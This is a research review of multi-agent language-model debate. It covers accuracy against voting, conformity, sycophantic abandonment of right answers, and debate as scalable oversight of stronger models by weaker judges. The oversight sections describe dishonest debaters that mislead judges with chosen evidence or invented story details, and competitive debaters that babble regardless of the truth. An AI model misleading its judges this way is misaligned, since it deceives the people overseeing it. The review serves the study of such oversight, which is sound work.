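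Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents whose initial answers had equal support. After reading the others' reasoning, agents with a wrong answer switched to an available right one 40.4% of the time, while agents with a right answer switched to a wrong one 32.1% of the time. This gap is evidence against the neutral model. But it was also about 8 points when agents saw only the others' choices, so the reasoning made right and wrong answers more persuasive by about the same amount.

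Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, found a clearer advantage for correct reasoning. They took messages from debates in which some agents were right and others wrong, removed every mention of an answer, and matched the right and wrong arguments for length. They tested Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B on two sets of questions, using a sample of 50 debates for each of the four tests. In every test, the odds of the right answer were at least seven times higher with the correct reasoning than with the wrong reasoning. These models could evidently make some use of an argument's content, though this doesn't guarantee a better group answer.

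The neutral model may also fit some language models better than others. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same debate protocol on two models, Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over a vote, while the newer Qwen3-4B improved and kept its lead in later rounds. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* reports a similar difference on logic puzzles. Agents that started in a correct majority nearly always stayed right, whatever the model, but models differed clearly in how often agents that started in a wrong majority switched to the right answer.

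Theorists have reached opposite conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about how a good response affects the next round. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote. In Hu and colleagues' model, a response that strongly fits the correct idea raises expected accuracy in the next round. Choi and colleagues' model has no such effect, so the two proofs are compatible.

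### Adding judgment to the counts

Several replies from 2026 keep the counting model but add something that favours the truth. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Learning from Self-Debate*, that addition is a "private critique", the agent's own assessment of what it has read. Suppose the critique adds $m$ counts in total. If it adds $mp$ of them to the right answer, belief stays where it is. Let $\delta$ be the expected number it adds beyond that. The expected belief after the round is then

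$$p + \frac{\delta}{S + m + n}.$$

In the example with counts of (3, 2), suppose the critique adds one count and on average gives 0.8 of it to the right answer. Then $\delta$ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.2/11, or about 0.618. A later critique of the same quality has less effect, because $S$ has grown. Zhao and colleagues derive essentially the same condition for improvement: the extra evidence must favour the right answer more than the existing counts do.

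Liu and colleagues also show how debate works against this gain. If $\rho$ is the correlation between agents' answers, $N$ agents are worth only about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

independent voters. In the five-agent example, $\rho$ is 0.05 after one round, which leaves the equivalent of 4.2 voters. Real debates can reduce this number much further. On questions where three agents initially disagreed, Batra and colleagues found that twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the agents reconsidered alone. Smaller gains from each critique and increasing correlation would together explain why accuracy often peaks after a round or two.

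Zhu and colleagues let agents attach confidence scores from 0 to 10 to their answers and give confident answers more weight. They prove that expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers are more often right. Zhu and colleagues also trained their models to report confidence accurately and to use one another's scores, because language models tend to be overconfident. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.0% on GSM8K with debate, compared with 84.7% for ordinary debate and 90.8% for a vote by the untrained model. Debate after training was therefore only 0.2 points more accurate than the vote, and some of its 6.3-point gain over ordinary debate may have come from the training itself.

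### Agents that differ

For each agent's belief to be a martingale, the agents must also be alike. Suppose one agent has counts of (9, 1), another has (3, 7), and both read both answers. The stronger agent's expected belief falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and the weaker one's rises from 0.3 to 0.35, while their average stays at 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that this average is a martingale if all agents read one another's answers and have the same total count. Differences between agents are therefore not enough to raise the average, but they can make it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer.

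Zhu and colleagues used this by sampling ten answers and starting the debate with five chosen to be as varied as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79.2% to 91.0%. Combined with the confidence training, this raised accuracy on GSM8K to 93.2%. But the method required twice as many initial answers as the five-answer vote they compared it with.

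Zhao and colleagues divide debate's gain over a vote into three parts:

$$\text{gain} = hr + ui - vl.$$

Here $h$ is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the initial vote is wrong, and $r$ is the fraction of these on which the debate recovers the right answer. On a share $u$, no agent starts with the right answer, and the debate finds it for a fraction $i$ of these. The initial vote is right on the remaining share $v$, and the debate changes a fraction $l$ of these answers to wrong ones. More varied agents can increase $h$, but this helps only if the debate recovers more right answers than it loses.

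One method adds small random changes to a model's weights and picks four versions that seem likely to complement one another. In repeated tests, these teams beat ordinary debate by about 1 to 2 points. The evidence that debate beats voting is weaker. In a separate comparison using Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% and a vote among 20 answers averaged 71.6%, but most of the lead came from 60 questions about morality. Without them, the averages were 78.3% and 77.5%.

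A debate can fail to use right answers that its agents already have. On 300 exam questions, one of the varied teams got 72.3% right in its first vote, but at least one agent had the right answer on 84.0%. After five rounds, the vote's accuracy had risen to 76.3%, but the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer had fallen to 76.3% too. By then, no agent had a right answer that the vote missed, so another round had none to recover.

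## How groups of models settle on wrong answers

A wrong consensus, in which all or most agents agree on an incorrect answer, is common even among fairly recent models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debate questions from MMLU-Pro. After three exchanges, all three models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions, or 14.1%. They had disagreed at first on 469 of these, so the debate produced most of the unanimity, though a vote on the first answers might have been wrong too.

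Groups can settle on a wrong answer in several ways. The agents may share a mistake before they read one another's answers. An agent with the right answer may give it up because most of the others disagree, or because one of them sounds very sure. A long transcript can also make answers worse, whatever arguments it contains. Finally, some agents may still have the right answer when the debate ends but be outvoted.

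*M3MAD-Bench*, which compares debate methods on 13 datasets, gives a rough idea of how common these causes are. The researchers sampled 100 failed debates and sorted them by hand. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's incorrect assumptions. In 17, the right answer came up during the debate but wasn't chosen as the final answer. In the other 18, either an agent with the right answer gave in to a wrong consensus or the debate deteriorated through repetition and lost formatting. However, agents that all started out wrong might well have failed without a debate, and a sample of failures can't show how often the same kind of exchange corrects a mistake.

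### Why similar models repeat a shared mistake

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain mutual reinforcement with a simple model of how an agent reads its prompt. The agent first infers a "latent concept", such as a reading of the question or a method of solving it, and then writes an answer that fits. Let $x$ be the question, $\theta$ a concept, and $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ the answers from the previous round. The agent's probability for the concept is then

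$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\, P(x \mid \theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

The first two factors give what the agent would infer alone, and the product is the influence of the other answers. Because the answers' effects multiply, a few similar answers can have a large influence. Suppose an agent alone would assign a probability of 80% to the right concept and 20% to a wrong one, and each answer it reads is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. Three such answers raise the probability of the wrong concept to 67%, and five raise it to 89%.

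Five matching answers should count as five only if each provides separate evidence. Copies of one model that make the same mistake for the same reason provide little more evidence than a single copy.

Estornell and Liu proved that as the number of similar answers grows, a single concept comes to determine an agent's next answer, outweighing both the dissenting answers and the question itself. They also proved that adding identical agents makes the leading concept less likely to change between rounds. Both results apply to very large groups, whether the majority is right or wrong.

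A third theorem concerns shared misconceptions. In their definition, a model has a misconception about the true concept $\theta^*$ if some wrong concept $\theta'$ seems to explain more than half of the relevant questions better:

$$P_{x \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[P(x \mid \theta') > P(x \mid \theta^*)\big] > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $D(\theta^*)$ is the distribution of questions that arise from the true concept. The more agents share the misconception, the lower their expected accuracy at the end of the debate. This prediction differs from the martingale result of Choi and colleagues, in which exchanging answers leaves average accuracy unchanged.

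To test for echoing, Estornell and Liu showed models 11 answers and controlled how many of them matched a randomly chosen target answer. The models became more likely to repeat the target as more of the answers matched it. Because the target was random, whether it was correct cannot explain the trend.

Mixing different models may do little to correct misconceptions they share. In *M3MAD-Bench*, mixed teams using Du and colleagues' protocol averaged 72.9% on three text-only tests. The best team of identical models scored the same, and the worst scored 63.6%. Mixing therefore avoided the risk of relying on a poor model but did not improve on the best one.

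### Giving up a right answer

*M3MAD-Bench* describes a debate in which an agent starts on a correct line of reasoning but abandons it after reading incorrect responses from its peers. The agent adopts their answer, and the whole group settles on the mistake. In a second debate, the same kind of exchange exposes a flaw in an agent's logic and leads to the right answer.

Sycophancy may contribute to the first pattern. The term usually refers to a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth, but Yao and colleagues studied it between agents. According to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, they found that disagreement declines during a debate and that this decline accompanies lower accuracy.

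*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested whether a majority of stronger models prevents such losses. The researchers formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On their own, these models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. Each team voted on its first answers, debated for two rounds and voted again. Every figure is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

| Team (% right before → after debate) | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
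|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

The teams with two copies of GPT-4o-mini had losses within the margin of error. The team with two copies of Llama and one of Mistral lost 7 to 8 points on every test, even though Llama, the stronger model, was in the majority. Of the ten teams in the experiment, all became less accurate on CommonsenseQA and seven did on MMLU, but six became more accurate on GSM8K. In many teams, accuracy kept falling from one round to the next.

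Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. The researchers tried to counter this with a prompt that promised a payoff for each correct answer and told the agents to maximize it. They borrowed the idea from surveys in which small payments made people's factual answers less partisan. With the prompt, agents switched from right to wrong answers no less often, and in many cases more often.

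This pattern could come from conformity or from uncertainty. An agent is more likely to be the only one giving its answer when the question is hard, and on a hard question it might change its answer anyway. Hao and colleagues' agents often did so without seeing any other answer. An experiment therefore has to separate the influence of other agents from the effect of being asked twice.

### Testing the prompt without the peers

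*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) included two such controls. In the debates, ten copies of a model answered, then revised their answers twice after reading the other nine. In the first control, each copy received the same kind of revision prompt, but with only its own previous answer. In the second, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without offering relevant arguments. All three conditions ended with a vote.

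They used some difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic, and GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger, less common ones.

| Test and model (% right) | Debate | Revision alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
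| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Revision alone beat debate in all six comparisons. The best evidence comes from Qwen on GSM-Hard, with 1,017 questions. The other rows use 100 questions each, run three times, and their error margins are too narrow because they were calculated as if the repeated runs were new questions. Even with these narrow margins, the gaps for Llama are not significant. The second control also has a weakness, because correct arithmetic from another problem might help a model solve its own.

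The debating copies agreed more but were right less often. On the hard MMLU questions, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's copies gave the most common answer after a debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that Qwen's agents adopted the most common peer answer from the previous round 73.4% of the time on GSM-Hard and 85.5% on MMLU. These rates include agents that followed a majority to the right answer, so they don't measure harm. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's debaters corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones.

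### Confident peers and long transcripts

Agents in these debates also favoured the first peer in their prompt. That peer always reported the highest confidence, so the design can't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of order. Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Qwen's debaters reported an average confidence of 95.1% on the MMLU questions and were right 59.9% of the time. Those with right answers were only 1.4 points more confident than those with wrong ones, compared with a gap of 4.2 points after revision alone.

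Ministral's results on GSM-Hard have a different cause. Its debaters abandoned 70.0% of their right answers but agreed with each other less than after revision alone, whereas conformity would have increased agreement. A limit of 350 tokens per answer probably explains much of this. When Bertalanič and Fortuna tried the same limit on MMLU, reading peers' answers led Ministral to write longer ones that were cut off, and 82.2% were unreadable. They kept the limit at 350 for GSM-Hard but raised it to 1,024 for MMLU, where Ministral's rate of adopting the most common answer then rose from 19.5% to 80.5% because truncation no longer hid its conformity.

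### Collapses against corrections

These losses have to be weighed against the mistakes that debate corrects. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) counted both in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. Three copies of a model answered a question from MMLU-Pro and then debated for three rounds. A "collapse" is a debate in which the initial majority is right and the final majority is wrong, and a "correction" is the reverse.

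Final accuracy can hide both the correct majorities that collapse during debate and the cases that debate corrects. In 200 debates between copies of GLM-4.6, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, because six of the 152 correct majorities collapsed and debate corrected five of the 48 other cases. A high rate of revision also does not imply a high rate of collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B changed their answers about equally often, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost only 2.2%.

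Across 6,925 debates, Li and colleagues found 253 collapses, 149 of which began in the first round. In the 6,525 debates between locally run models, keeping the initial majority would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. This weighs against stopping debates early or skipping them to avoid collapses. Debate did considerably better than a vote among three answers, although each debate used twelve answers.

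More selective intervention helped some models. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, Li and colleagues restored the initial majority whenever the first round had changed it. This prevented 74 collapses but lost 56 corrections. All the benefit came from four runs with models that were prone to collapse. In the other runs, the rule prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections. Early disagreement is a poor signal for stopping a debate because it precedes both collapses and corrections.

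Collapses and corrections both became less common when Li and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium. Collapses fell from 43 of 1,384 correct majorities to 33 of 1,491, and corrections fell from 78 of 488 wrong majorities to 49 of 402.

They also compared debate with private revision. Across 12 settings, debate was 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate, which at first seems to contradict Bertalanič and Fortuna's results. But private revision caused fewer collapses to a wrong answer and left more ties, which Li and colleagues counted as wrong. When they gave ties the credit that a random choice would earn, debate ranged from 1.6 points more accurate than private revision to 0.4 points less accurate. Much of debate's lead therefore came from settling ties among three agents, and ties are less of a problem with ten.

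### What agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose two answers are possible and each agent is right 60% of the time. If five agents answer independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are $(0.6/0.4)^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If four of them copied the first, the probability stays at 60%. Real debaters fall somewhere between these two cases. Independent samples from one model can also share a misconception, but they have not copied one another.

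Wang and colleagues' three models agreed from the start on 2,195 questions, and only 117 of these (5.3%) ended in a wrong consensus. On the 1,963 questions where the models first disagreed, about a quarter of the unanimous answers after debate were wrong. Disputed questions are harder, so the debate did not cause the whole difference. Initial disagreement is therefore a sign of a harder question, but someone who sees only the final answers can't tell whether the models disagreed at first. This is a good reason to keep the first answers.

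### Changing what agents read

Showing each agent fewer answers, the simplest remedy for conformity, had a limited effect in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests with Qwen. When debaters saw two peers' answers instead of nine, their rate of adopting the most common answer fell from 73.4% to 69.4% on GSM-Hard and from 85.5% to 77.2% on MMLU. Accuracy never exceeded that of revision alone.

Choosing which answers to keep more carefully may work better. Estornell and Liu combined three changes: keeping the answers that differed most from one another, keeping those most relevant to the question, and having a model list and correct the errors in each answer. On high-school questions from MMLU, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored 73%, while six copies scored 74% with ordinary debate and 79% with the changes. The corresponding scores for Llama 3 were 67%, 70% and 75%, but six copies of Mistral did no better than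 one. The changes worked best together, and some were harmful alone. Estornell and Liu measured difference and relevance by comparing numerical representations of sentences, which works badly for arithmetic. The correction step also needs extra model calls, and they did not compare the result with a vote that used the same number of calls.

Another approach is to share only confident answers or give them more weight. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group Perspective Matters* that this can make conformity worse, because models are often confident when they are wrong. Measuring the probability a model assigns to its own text has a similar flaw, because a fluent answer can be false. Even with the trained confidence scores of Zhu and colleagues, debate only matched an ordinary vote.

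Wu and colleagues instead train a small program to choose which peers each model reads, and a second to adjust the randomness of that model's next answer. Both programs learn from whether the final answer was right, so they need training questions with known answers. Wu and colleagues report better accuracy than existing debate methods and lower token use on mathematics and question answering. During a debate, however, the programs' only input is how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, so a group that is unanimously wrong looks much like one that is unanimously right.

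Assigning an opponent does not reliably solve the problem either. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Liang and colleagues' protocol with GPT-4o-mini averaged 60.1% on seven text-only tests, compared with 66.2% for a single answer and 68.7% for Du and colleagues' protocol. With Llama 3.1 8B, Liang and colleagues' protocol averaged 38.2%, nearly 13 points below a single answer.

### Right answers that lose the vote

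A better way of choosing the final answer might recover some of the correct answers that debate loses. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates between copies of Llama, at least one copy ended with the right answer on 69.3% of the hard MMLU questions, but the vote was right on only 45.0%. This gap overstates the group's ability because a copy can be right by chance. Ten random guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time.

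*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which two agents outvote a third. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six tests. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these (25.5%), so always siding with the dissenter would give the wrong answer about three times in four.

He and colleagues trained a classifier made of decision trees to recognise when the dissenter was right. It used 22 features of the debate, such as how often each side changed its answer and how much support each side's reasoning received from the other agents. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features, including ratings of each side's reasoning. The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided directly, it made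 70 correct changes and 94 incorrect ones, lowering accuracy by 1.4 points. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters.

The classifier's gain may be smaller on new questions because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test, using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. One test had only 33 split votes. With the best single threshold for all six tests, the gain was 1.1 points. The method also can't help when all three agents agree on the wrong answer.

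### Withholding an answer

If nobody can tell which answer is right, the system can pass the question to a person. Wang and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers. Each debater states a probability for every option, and the method averages these. It then needs $n$ calibration questions with known answers. For each one, it computes a score $s = 1 - P(\text{right answer})$, which is high when the debaters gave the right answer a low probability. For an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score at position

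$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when the scores run from lowest to highest. For a new question, the set contains every option with an average probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If only one option qualifies, the system gives that answer. Otherwise a person decides.

With 99 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the set contains the right answer. This "coverage guarantee" holds even if the debaters' probabilities are badly wrong, because bad probabilities only make the sets larger.

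The guarantee holds on average across questions, for a debate of fixed length. It doesn't mean that 95% of single-answer sets are right, or that each subject reaches 95% if the calibration mixes subjects. It also doesn't cover a system that stops the debate as soon as one option is left.

At the 95% level, the sets contained more than one option for 81.9% of the 586 wrong consensuses and 31.9% of the 3,434 correct ones. People would therefore have to review more than two correct answers for every wrong one caught. The amount of review varied greatly by subject. In law, the final threshold admitted any option with a probability of at least 0.3%, and the average set contained 6.9 of the ten options. In mathematics, nearly every set had a single option, but the method caught only 4 of 35 wrong consensuses.

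A much simpler rule did about as well. Sending a reviewer every question whose top answer had an average probability below 95% flagged 79.4% of the wrong consensuses and 26.8% of the correct ones. Conformal prediction adds the coverage guarantee and a list of the options that the reviewer should still consider.

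## Debating to win, to agree or to inform a judge

Researchers can instruct debating agents to defeat an opponent, to reach agreement, or to give a judge the information it needs to decide well. Du and colleagues' agents usually end up agreeing, while Liang and colleagues' debaters take opposing sides before a judge, normally a copy of the same model. Other researchers study whether debate can help a judge who is weaker than the debaters, such as a person checking the work of a model that knows more. The debaters' aim matters more in that case, because a weak judge can't easily tell when a debater is misleading.

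### A game in which lying should lose

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models whose answers people cannot check directly. Two agents read a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this zero-sum game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each agent should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

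"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination. Each agent picks the point that most damages the other's case, so a short exchange can replace a search through a very large tree of possible arguments. Both agents may also argue for the same answer, so the rules don't force either of them to lie.

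An analogy from computer science suggests how much a weak judge could gain. Replace the person with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question $q$. If one agent supplies a solution $x_0$, the program only has to check it, which is often much easier than finding it. If a second agent may reply with $x_1$, and so on, the first agent can win whenever

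$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

The first debater can win if some opening statement lets it answer any reply from the opponent with a further statement that leads the judge to say yes. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

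For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts will be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in two and give a count for each part. After about ten splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

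Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate on images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them. From six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of digits. In the debates, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when it did not.

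### When only the debaters can read the text

Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that a gap in knowledge stands in for a gap in reasoning ability. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did this with reading comprehension and changed the rules of the original game. Judges could question the debaters and no longer had to vote against anyone caught in a lie, so a debater could lose an argument about one claim and still win the debate.

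*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest gains. Each question was about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens and had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked the debaters' quotations as verified if they matched the text exactly. For every turn, the system generated 16 arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive.

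Khan and colleagues also tested "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer was right half the time.

| Judge (% right) | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and one with the text. People's accuracy after debate was close to the 89% that readers of such stories scored in an earlier study.

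More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because they improved more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. This is some of the best evidence for the claim about lying, though the study made debaters more persuasive by choosing among a model's arguments, not by training them to win.

But much of the gain came from the quotations. Judges did worst when debaters could only argue, better when they could argue and quote, and best when they could only quote. A debater with the wrong answer can invent a plausible version of the story in its own words, but its quotations are checked against the text, so it cannot make those up. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, which gives little support to the idea that longer debates gradually expose a lie.

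### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the gains extend to other tasks. It used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article that helped answer the question. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

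When the judges couldn't see the article, all but the weakest, Gemma 7B, were more accurate after a debate than when answering unaided. All four were most accurate when they could read the article themselves.

When no information was hidden from the judge, the results were mixed. On the text-only questions, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to that of Gemini 1.0 Pro and lowered that of Gemma 7B. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro when that model judged debates between copies of itself. Debate beat consultancy on these questions, but Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is a weak baseline because half of its advice is wrong by design.

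The difference makes sense if a judge who can't see the text mainly lacks evidence, which a debater can supply with a single verified passage. When the judge already has the whole problem, the debater has to improve the judge's reasoning, and a weak judge may not follow the argument. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's case.

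When the stronger model picked its own side, it chose the right answer on 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden, so a judge who deferred to it would do well. With an opponent present, judges deferred less. They caught many more of the stronger model's mistakes but sometimes rejected its correct answers, and their overall accuracy was no higher than in consultancy. Catching more mistakes may still be worth rejecting some correct answers in training, where rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

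### A critic who need not object

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let both debaters choose their positions. A proposer solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The judge saw the full problem in both cases.

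The judge's score was F1, which combines precision and recall. When the aim is to find wrong solutions, precision is the share of flagged solutions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge flags. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 for finding correct solutions, so a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

| Debater → judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge checked the claims: consultancy → debate |
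|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

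Debate helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge worked through the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, so the five pairings can't show which condition matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable, which alone might explain the pattern.

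Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain on programming problems, because adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap. Elasky and colleagues have not yet run this check on the puzzles. They also found that almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and that later rebuttals changed few verdicts. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. These experiments support adding one good critique much more than they support the long debates that the PSPACE argument depends on.

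### People who start with an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject a true argument because it contradicts what they already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this using COVID-19 claims, with some judges who shared the scientific consensus and others who were sceptical of it. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Under consultancy, accuracy fell most among judges who began with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

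*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the 507 participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study hid no text from the judges.

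People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. The two groups ended only 9 points apart, with fewer than a hundred people in each, so the evidence that debate beats consultancy here is weaker than the two changes suggest. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence.

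Language models that judged the same debates had less consistent results than people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did.

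Carro and colleagues also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate after reading it. They told some copies to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When the panel had to agree on a verdict, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three copies had started from the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Accuracy did not fall this way when the panel took a simple vote. Discussion after the debate made almost no difference for people.

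### Messages that carry no information

Chen and colleagues explain why debate can fail by looking at what each protocol encourages debaters to do. Suppose a judge must decide whether a text contains an error ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$). The judge starts with the debaters' first answers and reasons, $X_0$, and then reads their messages, $m_A$ and $m_B$. If $\Lambda_0$ is the logarithm of the odds of an error before the debate, the log-odds afterwards are

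$$\Lambda = \Lambda_0 + \log\frac{P(m_A \mid Y=1, X_0)}{P(m_A \mid Y=0, X_0)} + \log\frac{P(m_B \mid Y=1, X_0)}{P(m_B \mid Y=0, X_0)}.$$

A debater's message is useful to a judge only if its likelihood depends on whether the text contains an error. Suppose the judge first puts the probability of an error at 70%. If the debater would raise a certain objection 80% of the time when there is an error and 20% of the time when there isn't, hearing it should multiply the judge's odds by four, raising the probability to about 90%. But if the debater is just as likely to call the text "fundamentally flawed" when there is no error, that criticism should leave the probability at 70%.

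In a purely competitive debate, each debater wants to win whether or not its side is right. Both may therefore write equally forceful messages whatever the truth is, in which case the judge should ignore them. If the judge ignores them, neither debater can gain by writing anything else. Economists call this stable outcome a babbling equilibrium, and it occurs in "cheap talk" games, where sending a message has no direct effect on anyone's payoff.

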